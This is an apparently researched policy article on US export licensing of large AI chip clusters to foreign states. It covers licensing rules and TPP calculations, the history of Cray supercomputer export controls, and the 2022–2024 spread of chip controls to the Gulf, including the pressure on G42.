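# Government policy on exporting large AI compute clusters to foreign states

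## What an AI compute cluster is and how its export is licensed

An AI compute cluster is a group of thousands of specialised AI chips, networked in one or several data centres so that they can work on one task. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips in large clusters, and the United States controls exports of these chips. A government or company that wants to build a large cluster abroad may therefore need the US government's permission, which can come with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, decides whether to grant it. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), govern the export of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

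BIS first restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. It soon extended the restrictions to other countries, because buyers there can resell chips to China or rent them to Chinese customers over the internet.

### Inside a cluster

The basic unit of a cluster is a server. The server described in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) holds eight B200 chips, which have a total of 1,440 gigabytes of memory and exchange data over links with a combined bandwidth of 14.4 terabytes a second. A second network connects thousands of servers into a cluster. NVIDIA's *DGX B200* product page bases its training projections on 4,096 servers, or 32,768 chips. Clusters need electrical transformers, generators and cooling systems, and losing any of these can take a whole cluster offline, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*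 (2026). A working cluster also holds training data, proprietary software and model weights, none of which a customs officer would see. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

Clusters are used to train AI models and to run them once trained. Training runs enormous amounts of data through a model and adjusts its numerical weights after each batch. No single chip can do this for a large model, so developers split the work across thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. If the network connecting them is slow, expensive chips sit idle. Ten clusters of 10,000 chips in ten countries are therefore less useful for training than one cluster of 100,000, although developers do now link separate sites.

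The other job is running the finished model to answer queries, which the industry calls inference. A single answer needs far fewer chips than training does, and users get it faster if those chips are nearby, so companies have a commercial reason to put inference capacity abroad. Training can happen almost anywhere with enough power. Sources disagree about which job takes more of the world's computing. Brookings cites both the International Energy Agency's 2026 finding of a decisive shift towards inference and a 2025 report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear. The same chips do both jobs, which complicates export policy because a buyer can order a cluster to serve a local chatbot and later train a model on it.

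A cluster's size limits which models its owner can train. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, calls a 100-megawatt data centre "large, but no longer frontier-training scale". For comparison, it estimates OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips by December 2025. In the study's model, a 100-megawatt site in the United States is worth roughly $10 billion over its life and earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity.

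### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Two clusters with the same chips in the same city can pose quite different problems for the US government. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares four deals in the Gulf and finds large differences in who pays for, owns and operates the clusters. Those deals and the rental market include four basic arrangements.

In one arrangement, the chips belong to a foreign state-owned company. HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, agreed in 2025 to buy Nvidia chips for what it calls AI factories, and Chavez expects it to own and run everything in them. The US government can influence such a cluster mostly through the conditions it attached to the sale and its power to withhold the next shipment.

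A US cloud company can instead own the chips and run them abroad. Amazon Web Services plans to operate an "AI Zone" in Saudi Arabia with its own servers, though it has not disclosed who will own the buildings. An American operator is still subject to US law and can cut off a customer. But the host state may be able to use its own courts to compel the operator to hand over data.

A foreign firm can also host the computing for US tenants. G42, a state-backed AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), owns and runs data centres in which Microsoft operates its Azure cloud as a closed-off enclave. In September 2024, the US government approved chips for the facility that Microsoft operates under this partnership. Hosting and owning can be hard to distinguish. At the Abu Dhabi campus that G42 is building, G42 reportedly owns and funds the site, while OpenAI and Oracle are to run the core AI systems.

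Finally, a customer in another country can rent the chips and use them over a network, as a cloud client, without ever possessing them. This is called remote access. Only data crosses the border, so a law about shipping goods hardly applies. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with this by controlling the export of chips to the data centre that rents them out.

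### When a shipment needs a licence

An export licence is government permission for a particular export. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

The first step in licensing is to classify the item under the Commerce Control List, which assigns a number to each controlled item. The main entries for AI hardware are 3A090, which covers the chips, and 4A090, which covers computers and assemblies that contain them. Each has an ".a" paragraph for the most powerful products and a ".b" paragraph for a weaker tier. BIS introduced this split in October 2023 in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which also added ".z" paragraphs to nine entries to cover other equipment containing such chips.

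The exporter then looks up the destination in the EAR's Country Groups, which list countries by how the rules treat them. A:5 is the most favoured group. D:1 covers countries of national-security concern, D:4 those of missile-technology concern, and D:5 those under US arms embargoes, including China. A country can be in several groups at once. Until July 2026 the UAE was in Group B, which made it eligible for some standing permissions, but it was also in D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4, which removed many of them, as BIS explained in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Because the UAE was in D:4, AI chips exported there also needed a licence. BIS was then enforcing that requirement only for countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6.

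In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, meaning the movement of chips from an approved buyer or country to a prohibited one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that buyers with US headquarters are exempt in these countries if the exporter reports the transactions.

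An export to a harmless destination can still require a licence because of its end user. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company needs a licence if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself is located. The Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts as Chinese for this purpose. BIS introduced this test in November 2023.

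The last check is end use, because Part 744 of the EAR requires a licence for certain uses regardless of other licensing rules. These include certain missile work and, since November 2026, remote access above a set volume for companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. The requirements apply even to favoured buyers. When BIS exempted named UAE companies from chip licences in July 2026, it said the exemption did not override Part 744.

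### Who decides, and the alternatives to a licence

An application goes to BIS, which examines the item, the end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review any application under BIS's *Review of license applications by BIS and other government agencies and departments*. If they disagree, the case goes to interagency committees and can ultimately reach the President. Under BIS's regulation *Procedures for processing license applications*, the government must resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days of registration. Political decisions can take longer. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the first large approvals for G42 and HUMAIN after the Gulf deals of May 2025 came only in November. They included security and reporting requirements.

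Exporters often prefer to avoid individual licences, and the EAR offers two main ways to do so. One is a licence exception, a standing permission to export without an individual licence if stated conditions are met. The exporter decides whether the shipment qualifies, keeps records and is responsible for any mistakes. The Strategic Trade Authorization exception, for example, is available mainly for countries in Country Group A:5. BIS estimates that the paperwork takes about half an hour for a licence application and an hour and a half for an exception, but an exporter using an exception avoids the wait and the risk of refusal.

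Under the validated-end-user programme, BIS vets a foreign buyer or site once, in advance, and suppliers can then ship to it under a general authorisation. BIS extended the programme to data centres in 2024, with physical-security and cybersecurity standards that the site must meet up front, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's trade-law bulletin *Export License Exception Expanded*. The programme looks well suited to large clusters, but as of October 2025 Chavez had found no public report that any of the four Gulf projects had validated-end-user status.

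Conditions on an export are usually attached to the legal instrument that authorises it, so changing the instrument can remove them. The limits on Chinese remote access to data centres in the UAE were terms of export licences. As Just Security pointed out, those limits no longer applied to new shipments once BIS stopped requiring licences for favoured UAE buyers in July 2026.

### Why chips from Taiwan are covered

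Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and a chip can be shipped from Taiwan to the Gulf without passing through the United States. US law still applies to that chip through the foreign direct product rule. As BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* describes it, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it is within both a "product scope" and a "destination scope".

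A chip at the controlled performance level falls within the product scope if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories all depend on American tools and design software, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip, whoever designed it. The destination scope became worldwide in January 2025. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept it worldwide in November 2026 when it repealed most of the rule that had made it so.

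Not every export covered by the EAR needs a licence. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Japan is under US jurisdiction but normally needs none. That jurisdiction continues after delivery. If the buyer later sends the chip to another country, or transfers it to someone else in the same country, the need for a licence again depends on the destination, user and use.

### Measuring a chip

The regulations rank chips by total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

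TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because each of these operations is a multiplication followed by an addition. Manufacturers' advertised speeds already count both, so in practice one multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation must use the "dense" speed. Chipmakers also advertise a "sparse" speed, often twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros.

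For the B200, NVIDIA lists 36 petaFLOPS of dense 8-bit performance for a server of eight chips. A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second, so each chip manages 4,500 trillion:

4,500 × 8 bits = 36,000 TPP

At 4 bits the server reaches 72 petaFLOPS, or 9,000 trillion operations per second per chip, and 9,000 × 4 is again 36,000. That is 7.5 times the ordinary threshold of 4,800 for the ".a" tier in the October 2023 rule. The B200's successor, the B300, reaches 54,000 TPP, based on the 108 petaFLOPS of dense 4-bit performance that NVIDIA's *DGX B300* gives for eight chips.

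A cluster's total processing performance (TPP) is the sum of its chips' TPP. Applicants must enter this total on the licence form, according to the August 2026 copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. A cluster of 100,000 B200s has a TPP of 3.6 billion. The remote-access rule of November 2026 begins to apply at 12 million TPP, or about 333 B200s.

### Converting chips into megawatts

Governments and companies usually announce clusters by electrical power, whereas export licences specify a number of chips. Published conversions between the two differ by almost half. Lennart Heim, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, estimated that 5 gigawatts would be enough for 2.5 million B200s, or 2 kilowatts per chip, as reported in Fast Company Middle East's *UAE to build largest AI infrastructure facility outside the US*. Just Security gives a figure of 35,000 Blackwell chips for a 100-megawatt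 data centre, or nearly 2.9 kilowatts each. Phenomenal World (2026) identifies these licensed chips as GB300s, which combine B300s with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors.

The gap comes partly from the chips and partly from what each estimate includes. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million H100 equivalent AI GPUs* lists the power of the bare chips, while Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) gives the analyst firm TrendForce's estimate for a full GB300 server.

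| Source | Chip | What the figure covers | Kilowatts per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | B200 | Chip alone | 1.2 |
| Tom's Hardware | B300 | Chip alone | 1.4 |
| NVIDIA | B200 | Eight-chip server, 14.3 kW maximum | 1.8 |
| Gulf Today | GB300 | 72-chip server, about 140 kW | 1.9 |
| Fast Company Middle East | B200 | 2.5 million chips in 5 GW | 2.0 |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | GB200 | 100,000 chips in more than 200 MW | Over 2.0 |
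| Just Security | GB300 | 35,000 chips in 100 MW | 2.9 |

Heim's figure is only 12 per cent above the server's maximum draw, which leaves little for cooling, networking and electrical losses. The figure in Just Security is nearly 50 per cent above TrendForce's for the server, which leaves a generous allowance for them. The newer chip explains less than half of the difference of almost 0.9 kilowatts, since it draws 0.2 kilowatts more, or perhaps 0.3 with a proportional share of everything around it. The rest is probably overhead and rounding, though neither estimate includes a breakdown. One hundred megawatts is also the standard facility in the Carnegie model, which appears to have been built by two contributors to the Just Security article, so it may be a convenient size rather than a measured load.

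An estimate of 2 to 2.9 kilowatts per chip seems reasonable for this generation. At that rate, 100 megawatts supports about 35,000 to 50,000 chips, and 5 gigawatts about 1.75 million to 2.5 million.

Converting between chips and megawatts fails when the two figures describe different stages of a project. HUMAIN announced a first delivery of 18,000 GB300s for a planned 500-megawatt cluster. That works out to 28 kilowatts per chip, which is far too high, because the power figure covers the finished site and the chip figure covers only its first phase. Chavez assigns about 100,000 chips to the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, but TrendForce's calculation in Gulf Today gives the same number for the first 200 megawatts alone. At 2 to 2.9 kilowatts per chip, a full gigawatt would hold 350,000 to 500,000 chips.

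## Supercomputer exports from the 1980s to the 2000s

Supercomputers, the fastest computers of their day, raised many of the problems that AI clusters raise now. They were used to forecast the weather, but also to design nuclear weapons and break codes. American companies were the only suppliers until Japanese competitors appeared in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to control exports jointly.

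For seven years the arrangement was informal, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a study from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Arms Control. The governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines, and the US Commerce Department worked out security conditions with the manufacturer for each sale. These could include round-the-clock surveillance, audits of what the computer had run and limits on who could use it. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that the system worked until the mid- to late 1980s. Early supercomputers were large, few in number and dependent on long-term support from their makers, so it was hard to buy or run one in secret.

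### A weather computer for New Delhi

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The machine would produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, compared with more than 150 hours on weaker machines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (December 1986). President Ronald Reagan had promised India advanced technology in 1985. But the Soviet Union was India's main arms supplier, and India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Officials in Washington feared the technology would reach Moscow, or India would use the machine for defence work against Pakistan.

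The United States and India spent a year deadlocked over safeguards for the sale of a supercomputer to India. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and to inspect it without warning, and India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty. The two sides reached a tentative agreement in December 1986. Its terms were secret, but observers widely believed that the United States had dropped both demands, and Indian officials expected the Pentagon to resist. India had some leverage because it had also shown interest in a Japanese machine.

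India first asked for the XMP-24, a two-processor supercomputer from the Minnesota company Cray Research, but the US government considered it too advanced to sell to India. In October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington, India settled for the single-processor XMP-14 at $20 million. Cray had previously sold that model only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A second agreement set guidelines for later computer exports to India.

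The conditions enforced in New Delhi seem to have been stricter than those reported in 1986. People involved in the project told the Indian news site ThePrint that only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the computer room. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the machine was in the national weather-forecasting centre, under direct US security until 1994, and that the US government barred its use for space and nuclear research.

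The best evidence that these restrictions worked is an Indian complaint about them. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that "American highhandedness" had kept aeronautical engineers from using the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach 1993) reports that Cray cited the story as proof that its safeguards were sound. Cray had another sale to defend at the time, but the Indian engineers had no obvious reason to make up a story that the American guards had stopped them.

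### The Cray that India never received

That other sale was a $10 million Cray for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Cray built the machine around 1990, but US agencies were still arguing about how to keep it from helping India design nuclear weapons and missiles when India gave up in December 1992. By March 1993 nobody else wanted the 11-year-old technology, and the computer was in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where staff used it to test spare parts. Down To Earth's *Here come the "number-crunchers"* instead says that Washington refused the request in 1989, but Auerbach's account, in which the machine was finished and the licence left undecided, is more detailed.

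Meanwhile, India had put $10 million into developing its own supercomputer, the Param. It linked up to 256 small, readily available computers, each working on part of a problem. Auerbach reported that a Param cost $350,000 and that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy. The Param's customers included two Russian research institutes. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the affair a "horror story" that had hurt both American business and non-proliferation. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, thought it vindicated the policy because India had been forced to build its own machine.

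Workman's side probably overrated the Param. An engineer who had helped move the weather centre's programs onto it told Martin and Raghuram that its results were inexact and its performance unstable. The engineer had since joined Cray's new owner, and the Param's director replied that the machine had met its benchmarks with software written for a Cray. But India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own parallel computers, was also planning to buy a Cray in 1996 because its machines needed modification for some high-speed work. By then the Param's developers had sold only 30 machines in five years, four of them abroad, so their small industry was little threat to Cray.

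### Late approvals for China and Israel

The White House pursued some sales over the objections of its own agencies. Five days before he left office in January 1993, President George H. W. Bush went ahead with plans to sell China a Cray M92 supercomputer, which China said it would use only for weather forecasting. TIME reported that the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the intelligence agencies and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had all objected. Critics expected the machine to speed up Chinese weapons design, and some feared that China would share it with Iran.

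In November 1994 the National Security Council approved the export of a group of computers to Israeli universities, after five agencies had fought over them for months. The two largest ran at 5,225 and 6,796 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), the measure of computing speed in US export rules from the early 1990s. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, the Commerce and State Departments supported the Cray in the group, while the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the arms-control agency voted against it. The Energy Department then changed its mind about the Cray but opposed the smaller machines, reasoning that a bomb designer would run less risk of detection on a computer inside his own university.

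The Cray was to serve a network linking Israel's leading universities, including some that the Wisconsin Project, a critic of such sales, connected with nuclear and missile work. Cray's staff would have access to the machine at all times, but they would not watch it constantly and could not disable it. Israel could also use it to design aircraft, and even an expert would struggle to tell airflow calculations for aircraft from those for missiles. One official who had opposed the sale called the conditions "just a fig leaf". Monitoring would also be harder than in New Delhi, where guards had only one door to watch, because users in Israel could log in from several campuses.

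### The Stanford test

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the Stanford study to put such decisions on a firmer footing. Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on powerful computers rest on three premises:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security cannot be solved well without such computers.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on these problems.
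3. The computers have features that make them possible to control.

Without the first two there is no reason to have controls, and without the third there is no way to enforce them.

The study used these premises to find a range for the licensing threshold. The bottom of the range is the speed of the fastest computer that a country of concern can get anyway, by building it or by buying a model too common to track. The top is the speed required by the least demanding of the important military programs that need a faster computer than that. A threshold below the range burdens exporters without keeping computers from countries of concern, while a threshold above it lets those countries buy computers fast enough for at least one of the important programs.

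To find the bottom of the range, the researchers considered a machine's size, age, price and ease of upgrading, how many the maker had sold, and whether it sold through dealers. They judged that a popular model escaped control about two years after its launch. To find the top, they asked American weapons engineers for the smallest computer on which their programs would still be useful. In mid-1995 the bottom was at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, while a group of research programs began at about 7,000 and a group of military operations programs at 10,000. The researchers expected the bottom to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, by which time computers able to run some programs in both groups would be beyond control. Some important work already required only computers that were beyond control. The F-22, the most advanced US fighter, was designed on a 958-MTOPS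 Cray, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

The GAO, Congress's audit office, criticized the study in *Export Controls* (1998). It found no empirical evidence for the claim that exports of computers below 7,000 MTOPS were becoming impossible to control. For example, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand in the study, which included no estimate of what tracking would cost. The researchers had also looked only at American military programs, although their task included assessing what countries of concern could do. Their principal author said that the government did not collect the data for that assessment.

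Both criticisms are fair, and the second is more serious because it leaves the second premise untested. The Energy Department partly filled this gap in June 1998, when it concluded that better computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear testing, because they are most useful to a country that already has good test data. A new nuclear state could design a crude bomb on personal computers. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a follow-up that Stanford's CISAC published that year, still considered controls viable, "although much weaker than in the past", but reported difficulty finding military programmes that clearly met all three premises.

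### Clinton's four tiers

The Clinton administration used the study to set new export limits in January 1996. The administration sorted countries by criteria that included their weapons programmes, their own export controls, the risk of diversion and their relations with the United States.

| Tier | Countries | Licence required in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia and others | None |
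| 2 | South America, South-East Asia, South Africa and others | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, the Middle East and others | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers; above 7,000 for everyone |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan, Syria | All sales, with refusal expected |

The 7,000 limit is consistent with the Stanford study, but the 2,000 limit is not, because the study found that everything below 4,000 was uncontrollable. Officials could not explain to GAO where the 2,000 figure came from.

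Exporters to tier 3 countries now had to work out for themselves whether a buyer was military. Approved licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Early in 1997 Russia's atomic energy ministry announced that it had acquired five American supercomputers to help maintain its nuclear arsenal. Diamond's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* reported that the weapons laboratories had obtained them under the pretext of modelling soil and water pollution. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. A Sun Microsystems computer also turned up in a Chinese military research institute, after a Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold it without a licence.

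Congress reduced exporters' discretion in November 1997 through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The department and other agencies then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the notification limit, but only after giving Congress a written justification and waiting six months.

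The act also required a post-shipment verification, an on-site visit after delivery, for every such computer. GAO found that these visits could confirm a machine's location but not how it was being used. Energy Department laboratory officials said users could easily hide a computer's purpose and the inspectors had no computer training. Experts could have analysed the machine's internal records, but this would have been costly and intrusive. China allowed no visits until it reached an agreement with the United States in 1998, and Britain, France and Germany insisted on doing the checks themselves. By January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for computers that were no longer fast enough to fall under export controls.

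### How ordinary processors overtook the limits

Regulators set the limits as if a supercomputer were a single product with a fixed speed, but by the mid-1990s a customer could build up the same computing power from ordinary parts. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor version of a machine for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A buyer could start with the smaller version, which needed no licence, and add processors later without telling anyone.

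Users could also connect separate workstations over a standard network and divide a calculation among them. Goodman and colleagues saw that most such clusters were uncontrollable, since anyone could buy the parts and some of the software was free. But they did not use clusters to set their lower bound, because ordinary networks were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside an integrated machine. Clusters did well when each computer could work alone, as in image analysis, but badly at weather prediction, where the processors must keep exchanging results.

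In 1998, GAO asked federal agencies whether countries of concern had increased the performance of American machines in violation of the rules, and they had no evidence of it. A House committee reported the following year that Chinese users were linking weaker computers together. By then processors were improving so fast that the limits could not have stayed effective for long anyway. In 1997 an ordinary desktop ran at about 200 MTOPS, roughly the official threshold for a supercomputer in 1991. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

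Successive administrations responded by raising the threshold above which any tier 3 buyer needed a licence. It went from 7,000 MTOPS to 12,300 in 1999, to 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 in January 2002, a 27-fold rise in six years. The last figure was reportedly based on the speed of a popular server with 32 Intel Itanium processors, so the government had in effect set the limit to suit a product that companies wanted to sell. GAO complained that officials justified increases by pointing to what was already available, without clearly explaining which military uses they wanted to prevent.

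President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the controls because no meaningful measure was left to base them on. The 1998 act blocked this, and in 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing it. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of states that coordinates such controls, adopted a new measure based on 64-bit arithmetic.

### What carries over to AI clusters

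Linking processors together is a much weaker loophole today because export controls start with the chip. In the 1990s the government restricted complete computers while their processors were sold openly, and in 2003 it lifted controls on general-purpose processors for nearly every destination. Now a buyer who wants to connect 10,000 controlled AI chips needs permission for all of them. Buyers can still connect weaker, uncontrolled chips, but slow links between them would hold back training.

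Chip supply also favours the controls now. US companies or their licensees already designed nearly all the important processors in the 1990s, but they sold them by the million in personal computers and workstations. The best AI chips go mainly into data centres, and few companies can design or make them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an assessment of the January 2025 rule that again sorted countries into tiers, put China's Huawei at least one to two generations behind Nvidia and saw no replacement in the short term. India could build the Param from parts on the open market, but a government refused Nvidia chips today has no equally good alternative. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* identifies the equipment that makes advanced chips as a further control point.

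This advantage may not last, because fixed limits become outdated. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* describes the same cycle of outdated thresholds and repeated adjustment in current chip policy. Consumer chips are also hard to separate from data-centre chips, a problem that CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, considers partly intractable.

By the Stanford study's criteria, an AI server is also harder to track than a Cray. It is small, and one large site holds tens of thousands of chips, far more than the number at which the companies in the study expected to lose count. It is easy to find a finished cluster but hard to find a few missing servers. CNAS has proposed a chip registry and random inspections to catch diversion. These inspections would have the same weakness as the 1990s visits, because counting chips does not show what they are computing.

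The New Delhi arrangement has no simple equivalent either. Guarding the room worked because users had to pass the guards to reach the computer, which remote users don't have to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot import the chips. An operator can check its customers and keep records of their use, but it then faces the problem Cray had in Israel of recognising a forbidden calculation among permitted ones.

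It is also harder to set a limit on computing power for AI clusters than it was for supercomputers. The Stanford researchers could ask an engineer for the smallest machine that would run a particular weapons program. AI developers have no such minimum, because they can train a smaller model on fewer chips and accept a worse result. Any limit on a cluster's size therefore depends on how capable a model the exporting government thinks the buyer should be able to train.

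## Chip controls reach the Gulf, 2022 to 2024

The AI chip controls of October 2022 applied only to China. BIS began to require a licence to send the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them, to China, and it reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. BIS explained in the Federal Register that it wanted to limit China's access to advanced computing for nuclear weapons and other military uses, intelligence and surveillance. It cited China's announced goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and Chinese supercomputers that it believed had a role in nuclear weapons work.

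The Clinton-era rules had set a lower limit for military buyers in China than for civilian ones. BIS now considered such distinctions hard to apply. China's policy of military-civil fusion was removing the barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, which made it difficult to tell what an item was for. The 2022 controls therefore covered the whole country.

### Why the Gulf states came under licensing

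A control on shipments to China did not cover chips that a Chinese company bought through a subsidiary in Dubai. The US government first addressed this privately. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that officials had told it to get licences for some sales of its A100 and H100 chips, then its leading AI products, to certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East", Reuters reported.

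BIS turned this into a general rule in October 2023, which took effect on 17 November. It required exporters to get a licence to send the most advanced chips to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. The law firm Skadden (2023) counted about 40 such countries besides China, and another firm, O'Melveny, considered those in the Middle East the most notable additions.

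The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) gave two main reasons for the longer list. It cited press reports, which it considered credible, that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. It also wanted to disrupt diversion through other countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the changes would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions", according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). She expected to update the rules at least once a year.

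BIS had drawn up these country groups for purposes other than controlling AI. The Gulf states were in D:4 because of concerns about missile technology. BIS used the existing list as a rough guide to where chips might be diverted, but it was a poor guide in places. Malaysia and Singapore were in none of the three groups, so most buyers there needed no licence, although BIS would later identify both countries as having a high risk of diversion.

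The rule was milder for the Gulf than for China. BIS said it would generally presume approval for countries outside D:5, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and that requiring licences would give it "greater visibility" for monitoring and enforcement.

### The 2023 thresholds

The 2022 rule set limits on both a chip's performance and the speed of its links to other chips, and designers responded with products that fell just below those limits. In 2023, BIS dropped the limit on link speed and added one on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimetres. BIS meant the new limit to stop buyers from replacing a restricted chip with several smaller ones.

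| Tier | A chip falls in this tier if it has | Licence for a data-centre chip going to a Gulf state |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 | Required, with approval generally presumed |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Not required if the sale met the terms of a new licence exception |

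Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 have the same total TPP as one chip with 4,800. Under the density test, a 1,600-TPP chip is in the top tier if its silicon covers no more than about 270 square millimetres, because 1,600 divided by the threshold of 5.92 is about 270. A chip with the same performance and a larger area falls into the lower tier or is not controlled.

Under the new exception, called Notified Advanced Computing, an exporter sending lower-tier chips to China had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer. The same chips could go to the Gulf without advance notice, though not to military buyers. BIS also exempted chips below 4,800 TPP that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, which spared most gaming hardware. In practice, a Gulf buyer needed a licence mainly for the chips that a large training cluster would use.

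### Chinese companies outside China

The same rule introduced the headquarters test, which extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in every country. A Chinese subsidiary in the Gulf now faced a presumption of denial instead of a presumption of approval. BIS was thinking of Chinese cloud companies that might build data centres abroad to train models.

The test depended on who bought the chips, so it did not stop a Chinese company from renting them from an Emirati owner. BIS knew about this gap and asked cloud providers and others to comment on possible rules, including a duty to check customers' identities, but it imposed none in 2023. Meanwhile, it could restrict rentals in the Gulf only by writing conditions into individual licences.

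### Pressure on G42

American officials began pressing the UAE over its Chinese ties before chip exports to the Gulf required licences. The Washington Post reported in May 2024, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that these talks had begun about a year and a half earlier, when the White House was worried that China was building a secret military facility in the UAE. Officials told the Emiratis that "it's going to be hard to coexist in both systems" and that they would have to choose if they wanted American technology.

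In June 2023 the White House introduced Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and chair of G42, to executives from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. He told them his country was open to partnerships with American companies, which could displace the Chinese firms long active in the region.

G42 committed itself to the United States more readily than the UAE government did. In January 2024 the UAE's AI minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, said the country could not "afford to choose sides absolutely", while a G42 executive said the company was "going all in on the U.S. relationship". G42 had more at stake, because that month Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting it over its dealings with Chinese companies.

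Before Microsoft invested in G42, the Biden administration obtained assurances that G42 would sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, from its data centres, and work to keep advanced capabilities from reaching China. One official described the approach to the Post as "trust but verify".

Removing equipment is fairly easy to verify, since an inspector can look at the racks, but the divestment was less convincing. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that a fund overseen by Tahnoun took over the Chinese investments. Tahnoun's private investment firm is also G42's parent company, so he kept control of the stakes after they left G42. Some Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would break completely with China, according to Fortune (2025).

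### Microsoft's investment and its licence

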